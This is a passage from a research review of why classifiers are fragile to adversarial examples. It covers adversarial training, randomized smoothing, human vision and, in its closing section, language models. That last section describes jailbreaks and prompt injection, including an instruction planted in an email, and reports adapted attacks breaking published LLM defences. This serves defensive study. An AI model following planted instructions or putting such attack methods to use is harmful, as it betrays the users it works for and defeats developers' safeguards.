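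Adversarial training also reduces memorisation, but not by much. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training labels, 994 of which were random. Since 15% of the 60,000 training images is 9,000, it must still have fitted almost 90% of the random labels.

Later theory supports the link between fitting noise and fragility. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) derives conditions under which fitting noise leaves ordinary accuracy intact but the error under attack becomes very large. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem on mislabelled balls and shows that the type of model can make the harm much worse. Its experiments also indicate that human labelling mistakes do less damage than random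 label flips, so experiments with random flips probably overstate the effect in ordinary datasets.

Cleaning the labels would not be enough to remove fragility. Sanyal and colleagues reach this conclusion, and Gilmer and colleagues' ReLU network was fragile on their two-spheres task, which has no wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the remaining fragility partly to decision boundaries that are too simple. In one test, they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its answers into broader groups. It made fewer errors under attack than a network trained directly on the broader groups, at every perturbation size they tried.

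### Rounding errors

Rounding errors, which occur because computers store numbers with limited precision, are the clearest case of an implementation artifact. They can invalidate a proof of robustness. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, and no perturbation smaller than that distance can change the label. But if rounding makes the computed distance slightly too large, some perturbations between the true and computed distances can change the label even though the certificate rules them out.

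*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search for adversarial examples in this band. An attack counted as successful if the perturbation's length, as ordinary software computes it, was within the certified distance. In theory no attack should succeed, but attacks succeeded in over 50% of cases for random linear classifiers and 15% for an MNIST network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) concerns the same weakness in formally verified networks. Replacing ordinary arithmetic with interval arithmetic removes this problem, because interval arithmetic tracks a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result and the certificate is based on the pessimistic one.

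Rounding errors are far too small to explain ordinary adversarial examples. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, an attack of one brightness step per value lowered the score by 5.9. Rounding in the usual 32-bit format typically changes that score by less than 0.0001. Rounding also can't explain why the same altered image fools networks with different architectures, whose calculations round differently. The wrong coefficients in Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network would produce errors even in exact arithmetic.

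### Models that are not deep networks

Fragility does not require depth, since linear classifiers were among the first models to fail, in Biggio and colleagues' PDF filter and Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments.

Kernel methods score an input by its similarity to stored training examples. With the common Gaussian kernel, a width parameter sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the width is small, only the closest examples matter and the method behaves much like nearest-neighbour classification. If the width is large, the score changes almost linearly across the data, and the method can share the weaknesses of a linear classifier. The random-features models that Bombari and colleagues proved non-robust at any size are approximations of kernel methods.

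Sanyal and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour classifier was far more robust than ordinarily trained networks on groups of points in a plane. But a plane has only two dimensions, and with photographs the method needs far too many examples to be accurate. It also fits every training label, including the wrong ones, so the theorem on mislabelled balls fully applies to it.

A decision tree applies a series of tests to single values, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5. An attacker can change the tree's answer only by changing the result of at least one test on the input's path. Suppose pixels are uniformly random, each test uses a different pixel, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8 brightness steps. Each tested pixel then has a 6.3% chance of being close enough to its threshold for the attacker to move it across. With 10 tests, at least 52% of inputs are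 safe, and with 20 tests, at least 27%. Each additional test gives the attacker another chance, so a tree that needs many tests for accuracy loses much of this protection. It loses less if pixels are usually far from the thresholds, as in MNIST.

None of these models is both robust and as accurate as deep networks on photographs. But they show that fragility depends on which values a classifier uses and how much evidence each provides, not on whether the classifier is a neural network.

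### Adversarial training

The most successful change has been to the training objective. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network, x an image, y its label and δ the perturbation. This is called a minimax problem, because the trainer minimises what the attacker maximises. In practice, the two take turns:

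1. For each image in a batch, the attacker starts from a random perturbation within the limit ε, often 8 brightness steps.
2. The attacker moves every value by 2 brightness steps in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any change that exceeds ε. This repeats about 10 times.
3. The trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and the process starts again with a new batch.

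The attack used in adversarial training only approximates the worst case, so the trained model has no guarantee of robustness. If the attack is too weak, training can lower the loss by obscuring the slope that the attack follows. Each training step also takes more computation than an ordinary one, nine times as much according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

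The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 brightness steps. Most of the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, but the two from late 2020 are the slightly lower figures that the original papers reported. All are upper estimates.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
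| Best in late 2020 without extra images | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Best in late 2020 with extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Best in the July 2026 comparison below | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The best model has the same 94-layer Wide ResNet architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks their network first on the same leaderboard, so the records in the two sources differ by 1.6 points. In both, the top model still fails on about a quarter of the images. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 models date from 2024 at the latest, and newer methods continue to make gains. Huang and colleagues report consistent improvements from also training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features.

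#### What more scale buys

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Versions of the formula also account for the quality of the artificial images. With good images, they found that N and D should grow at about the same rate. Following the formula, they trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of computation.

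The formula also predicts that robust accuracy flattens out near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this ceiling to attacks that change what people see in the picture. Getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain. The predicted ceiling depends on the assumed form of the curve. All the networks were also Wide ResNets trained in much the same way, so a better method could follow a different curve.

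Much of the recent progress came from training on artificial images, which complicates the explanation that robust learning needs more data. Huang and colleagues note that the standard method trains the image generator on no additional real data. Any information about the classes in the generated images must therefore come from the generator's training images or its design. So either the original 50,000 photographs contained more information useful for robustness than direct adversarial training extracted, or the generator's design supplied useful assumptions about images. Either way, part of the apparent need for data came from a weakness in the training method.

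#### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel also measured how much clean accuracy models lose when they are trained adversarially. The last column compares each model with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, where published figures exist.

| Dataset and attack | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
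| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The loss of accuracy is smaller for the best models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with about 96% for typical ordinary networks with the same architectures. Accuracy and robustness have therefore risen together as training improved, which would be surprising if the two strictly conflicted on these images.

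Sanyal and colleagues suggest one reason why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. An ordinary network memorises training images that are unusual for their class, which helps it classify similar images in the test set. Adversarially trained networks tend not to memorise these images, much as they don't memorise some wrong labels. Training a ResNet-50 against ℓ2 perturbations of size 1 lowered its accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% on clean training images and from 95.25% to 81.62% on clean test images. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks are also less confident, typically giving the right label a probability of 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often give it 95% or more.

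### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a provable degree of robustness. To label an image, it makes many copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that label, with p above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

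can change the answer. This distance is the certified radius. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, it is 1.16.

The formula matches Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to a flat boundary, but here it is a guarantee for boundaries of any shape. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all the regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the region on one side of a flat boundary loses its share fastest when the cloud moves directly away from it. Even that region keeps more than half of the cloud until the cloud has moved by σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so the original label keeps its majority up to that distance. Because p has to be estimated from a sample, there is a small chance that a certificate is false. Hidden gradients can't create a false impression of robustness, because the proof doesn't depend on any attack.

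The difficulty is with ℓ∞ attacks. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains that the certified ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, because changing each of d values by ε produces a change of ℓ2 size ε√d. The table shows the noise needed to certify 8 brightness steps when p is 99%.

| Image | ℓ2 size of 8 steps on every value | Required noise σ |
| --- | --- | --- |
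| MNIST, 784 values | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| 224-by-224 colour, 150,528 values | 12.2 | 5.2 |

For the largest image, the noise is five times the whole range from black to full brightness.

Other kinds of noise don't avoid the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick et al., 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness at radius ε for every base classifier must have a typical size of order ε√d on 99% of the pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) gives the matching limit on the certifiable radius. For an ℓp norm with p above 2, the limit shrinks as d^(1/p − 1/2), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. The paper also shows that Gaussian noise is already about as good as any other noise that treats pixels independently.

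The noise need not drown out the useful information in large images if the extra pixels are redundant, although Blum and colleagues conclude that it eventually will. Copying each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture into a 7-by-7 block enlarges the picture to 224 by 224. A classifier can then average each block, which reduces noise of 5.2 to 0.75, the level that the small picture needed, so the larger picture is no harder to certify. But averaging would remove fine detail from a real photograph, and noise of 0.75 is already severe for a small picture. Ford and colleagues' network had only 77.5% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.15.

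*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that even the certified ℓ2 radius shrinks as dimension grows. It cites an upper bound of 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a certain share of the noise. But for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ per pixel, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the bound stays near 5σ in every dimension. The certified radius shrinks only if the total length of the noise is held fixed.

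These theorems apply to guarantees that must hold for every base classifier, including the most fragile, so they don't limit how robust a particular classifier can be. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states a similar limit for methods that use only p, and notes that measuring more about the classifier could give larger radii. One method that takes such extra measurements was 100 times slower. Adversarially trained networks withstand AutoAttack on about three-quarters of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size where smoothing can certify very little.

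### Changing two things at once

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 75% on the same images, so the task does not make every classifier as fragile as an ordinary one. Wide ResNets trained by gradient descent scored at both ends of that range, so neither the architecture nor gradient descent forces a network to fail completely. The gain came from changing the training objective, which supports the view that much of the fragility comes from the method. The images that still fail could reflect a lack of data or computation, a remaining flaw in the method, or a limit of the task.

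No single component has had a comparable effect on photographs. But replacing parts one at a time can understate their importance if several of them cause fragility together. Galloway and colleagues tested one such combination by training a fully connected network on enlarged MNIST digits, with and without batch normalization and with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives accuracy when an attack could change each pixel by about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

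| Training | 28 pixels a side | 56 | 84 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch normalization, no weight decay | 22.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 66.7% | 53.2% | 47.6% |
| Batch normalization and weight decay | not reported | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| Weight decay, no batch normalization | not reported | 87.9% | 87.9% |

At 56 pixels, removing batch normalization alone gained 45 points and adding weight decay alone gained 58, but doing both gained 79. Weight decay also removed almost all of the decline with image size, though it lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points in the network without batch normalization. Galloway and colleagues conclude that fragility has no inherent relationship with input dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had seen fragility grow with dimension after ordinary training, which Galloway and colleagues attribute partly to the batch normalization in those networks.

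The result is consistent with the theorem that enlarging digits doesn't make the best possible classifier more fragile. But Galloway and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty separately for each image size, so the training still had to compensate for the added dimensions. The attack was also only a tenth the size of the 0.3 limit common in MNIST tests, and digits are much easier to classify robustly than photographs. Ordinary components and settings can therefore account for a large share of fragility on an easy task. On CIFAR-10, however, even the best combination of architecture, data and adversarial training leaves about one image in four open to attack.

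## Whether human vision shows that robustness is possible

People can still read most of the attacked pictures that fool the best networks. This suggests an argument against a task-level cause, which Bubeck and colleagues among others have used:

1. People classify the same photographs that networks do, with the same number of pixel values.
2. They do so accurately, and small perturbations do not change their answers.
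3. An accurate and robust classifier for photographs therefore exists, so high dimension does not make every classifier fragile.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if people could resist a class of adversarial examples, this would be an "existence proof" for a similar mechanism in machines. But it is hard to establish that people do resist them.

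### Nobody can compute gradients through a brain

To attack a network, researchers calculate how its output responds to a change in each pixel value. They can't do this calculation for a person, and measuring a person's response to each change would be impractical. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so testing each one once would take more than 1,150 sessions of 130 trials. Most trials would also provide no information, because a person shown a slightly altered picture of a cat still answers "cat".

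Researchers therefore test people with random noise or with perturbations computed for networks, and both are weak tests. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, estimated that people withstand random perturbations up to an ℓ2 size of about 30. But if a person erred on 1% of random perturbations of that size, Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary would put the nearest error at a distance of only 0.18. Perturbations made for another system can also fail to reveal nearby errors. Nakkiran's attack nearly always fooled its target but hardly ever fooled a freshly trained network, which doesn't show that the second network was robust.

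Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, show how much it matters which system an image targets. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labelled differently by two of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Ten people then chose between the two labels for each picture. Each network agreed with people about 50% of the time, which is chance, on pictures that targeted it, and 65% to 72% of the time on pictures that targeted the other networks. Each person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants about 86% of the time.

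The 50% average follows from arithmetic, because when two networks always disagree, a person always agrees with exactly one of them. The finding is that none of the four did clearly better than its rivals. The same arithmetic would apply to two people if someone could make pictures on which they always disagreed. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individuals may have their own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because nobody can target a particular observer.

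### Perturbations made for networks also sway people

Elsayed and colleagues tried to make perturbations that would also fool people. They optimised each one to fool ten networks at once and added a layer that imitates the eye's blurred vision away from the centre of gaze. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps, which is visible but does not hide the object. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then saw flashing patterns that cut short their processing of it, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

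As a control, some pictures carried the same perturbation upside down, which had almost no effect on networks. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the increase was between 4 and 9 percentage points. Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which neither label was right, such as an aeroplane in a cat-or-dog session. People chose the perturbation's target label more often than chance, which simple damage to the picture cannot explain.

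The brief display may have mattered, since Elsayed and colleagues judged that their perturbations generally do not fool people who have unlimited time. They suggest that feedback connections in the brain may make people more robust, or that people may remain just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that networks without feedback cannot generate.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. They showed people two versions of one picture side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. The table gives the share of choices that matched the networks' predictions, as a 95% interval over all perturbation sizes.

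| The two versions | Question | People | Choices as predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cat, altered to look more or less like a cat to networks | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object, altered towards "cat", and the same with the perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 55–57% |
| Another object, altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (or truck-like) | 389 | 55–57% |

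Other participants judged other classes, such as dogs and bottles. The last design is the most convincing because participants gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on the question, so they could not have been choosing the sharper or less damaged picture each time.

Even a change of 2 steps had a measurable effect. In the last design, people shown this change chose as predicted 52% of the time, as they would if the perturbation determined 4% of their choices and the rest were random. For a network that was not used to make the perturbations, the corresponding figures were 85.3% and 71%. The predicted choices were not errors, because neither picture showed the class in question. When people were asked to name what a picture showed, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. The experiments therefore show that people are slightly sensitive to the same patterns as networks,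 but not that small perturbations make people misclassify photographs.

Agreement between people and networks can also arise from guesswork. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often predict the label a network will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) traced much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and found that agreement fell to near chance when the choice of images and labels was controlled.

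### Single neurons in monkeys

Electrodes in an animal's brain allow a more direct attack. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. They could not compute gradients through the monkey's brain either, so they built a substitute and improved it over six days:

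1. They fitted a network to predict the response at each recording site.
2. They computed perturbations that should change the predicted response as much as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures and recorded the real responses.
4. They refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the process the next day.

Sensitivity here is the change in a site's response divided by its usual variation across ordinary pictures. The 21 sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher than measured, because the attack relied on an imperfect model. For perturbations of ℓ2 size 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and the sixth day as the model improved.

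People asked to detect perturbations of size 1 were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Perturbations with an average size of 4, or under 3 brightness steps per value, could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from the category that normally excites it least as to one from the category that excites it most.

Recognition depends on many neurons together, so the sensitivity of individual neurons does not necessarily make an animal's recognition fragile. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors across the population of neurons, or that primate recognition may be less robust than it seems. They recorded neural responses, not the monkey's judgements, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. But it removes one reason for confidence in human robustness, the belief that the neurons behind recognition hardly react to tiny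 changes.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Gaziv and colleagues tested human judgements directly, using perturbations computed for adversarially trained networks. They showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. At an ℓ2 size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the perturbation aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in a real picture of the target category up to that size.

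Brief viewing does not explain this, because the results hardly changed across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. People were still more robust than the networks. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second network trained in the same robust way.

It is debatable whether this perturbation is small. An ℓ2 size of 30 amounts to about 20 brightness steps per value. That is far larger than the perturbations that fool ordinary networks, but two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, above a size of 20, pasting a small object into the picture is enough to fool people.

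Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks of a standard size can change what people see in an image. Their best CIFAR-10 network failed on 2,629 of 10,000 test images when each pixel value could change by up to 8 brightness steps. Three members of the research team labelled those 2,629 images and averaged about 64% correct. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the team's scaling formula predicts for networks.

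They classed 727 of the images as invalid, because fewer than two of the four raters gave the original label and no person gave it with high confidence. Most of these showed no clear object. But for 39%, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and some clearly depicted the wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The match with the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence. Three raters from one team are a very small sample. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions, which suggests that a third or more of their errors had nothing to do with the attack. On the other hand, the perturbations targeted the network, and people might do worse than 90% under perturbations that targeted people.

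### Who decides the right label

If the right label for a picture is whatever people see in it, people cannot be wrong, so they are automatically robust under the error-region definition. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original picture's label and using the judgement of people with unlimited time as the standard for people with limited time. They acknowledge that testing people with unlimited time would require a better standard than visual labelling.

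The label of a frog photograph doesn't depend on what people see in the altered version, because the camera was pointed at a frog. By the corrupted-instance definition, a person who sees a dog after the attack is wrong. This doesn't prove that every classifier must fail there, because one could keep answering "frog" unless a permitted change to a real photograph of a dog could produce the same picture. Two photographs 130 apart can't be turned into the same picture if each can be changed by at most 30, although an unusually similar pair could. The changes in what people see therefore establish a limit for classifiers that judge as people do, but only suggest one for the task.

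### What people have that networks lack

Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences from standard networks that might explain why human vision is more robust: richer experience than a collection of still pictures, many goals besides naming objects, an explicit sense of three-dimensional structure, and feedback connections. For each, they cite studies in which networks became more robust when researchers added something similar.

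The eye also sees sharply only at the centre of gaze and moves to build up a scene. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a network that imitates this and reports an average improvement of 27% over a standard transformer under a range of attacks. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that random variation like that of biological neurons makes networks more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Both results call for the usual caution, since either change might make the tested attacks fail without making the network more robust.

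If the task itself causes fragility, every classifier for that task must be fragile, including one that blurs the picture first. So if the human eye and brain together were robust, they would refute a task-level cause, even if the eye's blurring leaves the brain with a lower-dimensional problem.

Imitating the brain and training against attacks lead to different results. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep* reports that networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex became more robust when the activity came from later stages of processing. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the monkey visual cortex than other networks were. Their similarity score was 0.27 with the monkey data and 0.69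 with one another.

### The levels of cause that remain

People can still recognize images perturbed to fool ordinary networks, so the perturbations do not remove the information needed for the right label. That rules out one version of a task-level cause. Human vision does not show that a classifier could withstand every small perturbation, because nobody has tested whether people can. Adversarially trained networks are better evidence on that point, since they keep much of their accuracy under attacks aimed directly at them.

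Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations computed for networks push people's choices in the same direction. An implementation-level cause cannot explain this shared sensitivity, because brains have no batch normalization and do not round to 32 bits. The effect appeared with two quite different network architectures, and Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to statistical patterns in natural images, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of predictive but fragile features. However, the shared effect is small, so the much larger response of ordinary networks needs a further explanation.

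That explanation could be learning-level, if people are more robust because they have seen far more and better data, or method-level, if they are more robust because of how they learn and process images. Comparing people with networks cannot show which is right, because they differ in data, goals and architecture at once.

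## Whether the argument carries over to language models and game-playing programs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give wrong outputs when someone designs the input to cause them. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model's developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats both as instances of problems that researchers had already studied for a decade in image classifiers and other systems. That is a good reason to test defences in the same way, but the theorems about high-dimensional spaces, as stated, mostly do not apply to text.

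### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can darken a pixel by one brightness step, but there is no similarly small change to a token such as "cat". The number of changed words is also a poor measure of the size of a change, because inserting "not" can reverse the right answer while paraphrasing the whole text can leave it the same.

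Adversarial training needs a definition of what the attacker may do. For images, researchers usually allow every change below a fixed size. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) states the same training objective but allows any change that leaves the correct output the same. The paper points out that nobody can know this set of changes in advance, so developers train against the attacks they know and attackers then find others.

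A wrong output is also harder to recognise, because it is often a breach of the developer's rules or the user's instructions rather than a wrong label. Zaremba and colleagues report that human evaluators often struggle to agree on whether an answer to a harmful request breaks the rules. Robust accuracy has no exact counterpart here because there is no agreed definition of an error or agreed perturbation size.

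Shafahi and colleagues' theorems assume that each class has a probability density on a sphere or cube, and text has no such density. Fawzi and colleagues' results assume that the data come from a generator whose output changes only slightly when its latent vector changes slightly, but text changes in discrete steps, from one word to another. The results on Gaussian noise, including the guarantee from randomized smoothing, assume that each input value can change by any amount.

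Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem can be applied to text because it works with any distance, including the number of changed tokens. Suppose a text has n independent tokens and a model is wrong on 1% of such texts. By a standard inequality, 99% of texts are then within about 3√n changed tokens of an error, or 96 tokens for a text of 1,000. But words in real text depend heavily on their neighbours, and independent tokens would produce gibberish. Changing a tenth of the tokens would also be easy to notice.

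Explanations that concern learning or neural networks transfer more easily. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the rest of the network is usually a continuous function of those lists. That function can be too steep for the same reasons as in an image classifier, but an attacker can use only lists that correspond to real tokens. Nasr and colleagues find that gradient attacks, which break most image defences, are still unreliable on text.

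### Model size, training and time to reason

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran experiments that closely resemble those on images. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam, and let an attacker add a short string of tokens that didn't change the correct label. Even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ different strings.

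Increasing model size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar result for chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more resources to attack but did not become correspondingly more resistant to jailbreaks.

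Adversarial training helped much more. In each round, Howe and colleagues took 200 examples that fooled the current model and added them to its training pool. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation.

The robustness depended partly on where the added text appeared. Models learned to resist strings at the end of the input. Large models kept most of their robustness when the string moved to a point 90% of the way through, but no model did so reliably when it moved to the beginning. At every model size, an attacker could also keep pace with the defender while increasing computation more slowly. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think it might eventually shift to defenders.

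Language models can also spend more computation on each answer. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models that work through a problem in text before answering. Longer reasoning made most attacks less successful, and in many cases their success rate fell towards zero, without any adversarial training for those tasks. Longer reasoning also generally improves ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually makes an image classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

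Longer reasoning clearly helped only where the rules were unambiguous, as in arithmetic problems with one right answer. For harmful requests, attackers kept finding wordings that did not clearly break a rule. Longer reasoning did not stop them, because it cannot settle cases that the rules leave open.

Later work limits the finding in other ways. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller, openly available models also benefit from extra computation, but that longer reasoning makes them less robust if the intermediate steps are accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model size does not explain the difference. Reasoning may therefore amplify the robustness a model gains from training more than it replaces that robustness.

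### Published defences under stronger attacks

These success rates apply only to the attacks that researchers tried. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result of adapted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions or markings in the model's input | 3 | Success rate above 95% for all three |
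| Training on attacked examples | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate program that filters suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden test for signs of manipulation | 2 | 95% for one; for the other, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

The defences failed far more often under strong tests than under weak ones. Against one of the trained models, 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adapted attacks. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different tasks. They also gave attackers ample computation, so the results show that the defences can fail, but not how much computation an attack needs in practice.

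The search for attacks also differed from the search in image experiments, where simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people can. Over 500 people competed to break the defences. On a selected subset of cases, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images.

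Nasr and colleagues compare the failed training defences with early attempts to train image classifiers on fixed or weak attacks, which also failed against new attacks. Image classifiers became substantially more robust only when training searched for strong attacks on the current model. The experiments therefore do not show that this kind of training would fail for language models, although it would still need a definition of the attacks to search for.

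### Two causes of prompt injection

Discussions of prompt injection often treat two causes as one. The first is sensitivity, meaning that the model's output changes when it shouldn't, as also happens with image classifiers. The second is that the model receives instructions and data in the same sequence of tokens.

Sensitivity causes failures even when a model does not confuse instructions with data. Howe and colleagues' spam classifiers treated the whole email as data, and attacks still fooled them. Separating instructions from data would not prevent most jailbreaks either, because the user is entitled to give instructions and the model fails by following ones it should refuse.

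Putting a user's instructions and other people's text in the same channel can cause failures even in a model that is not overly sensitive. Suppose a user pastes in an email and asks for help with it, and the combined text includes "send this to the accountant". That sentence may be a request from the user or part of the email. If the tokens are identical in both cases, no model can act correctly in both. The same problem arises when an attacker can turn a 3 and a 7 into the same picture. In the email example, though, the limit comes from how people designed the input, and a reliable mark of who wrote each part would remove it.

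Even if trusted text were marked, the model would still have to treat it differently from the rest of the input. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke included some that marked the trusted text or trained the model to keep instructions and data apart. Zaremba and colleagues say that a model must separate the parts of the input and must also apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. They claim that longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules.

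#### Whether anyone can eliminate it

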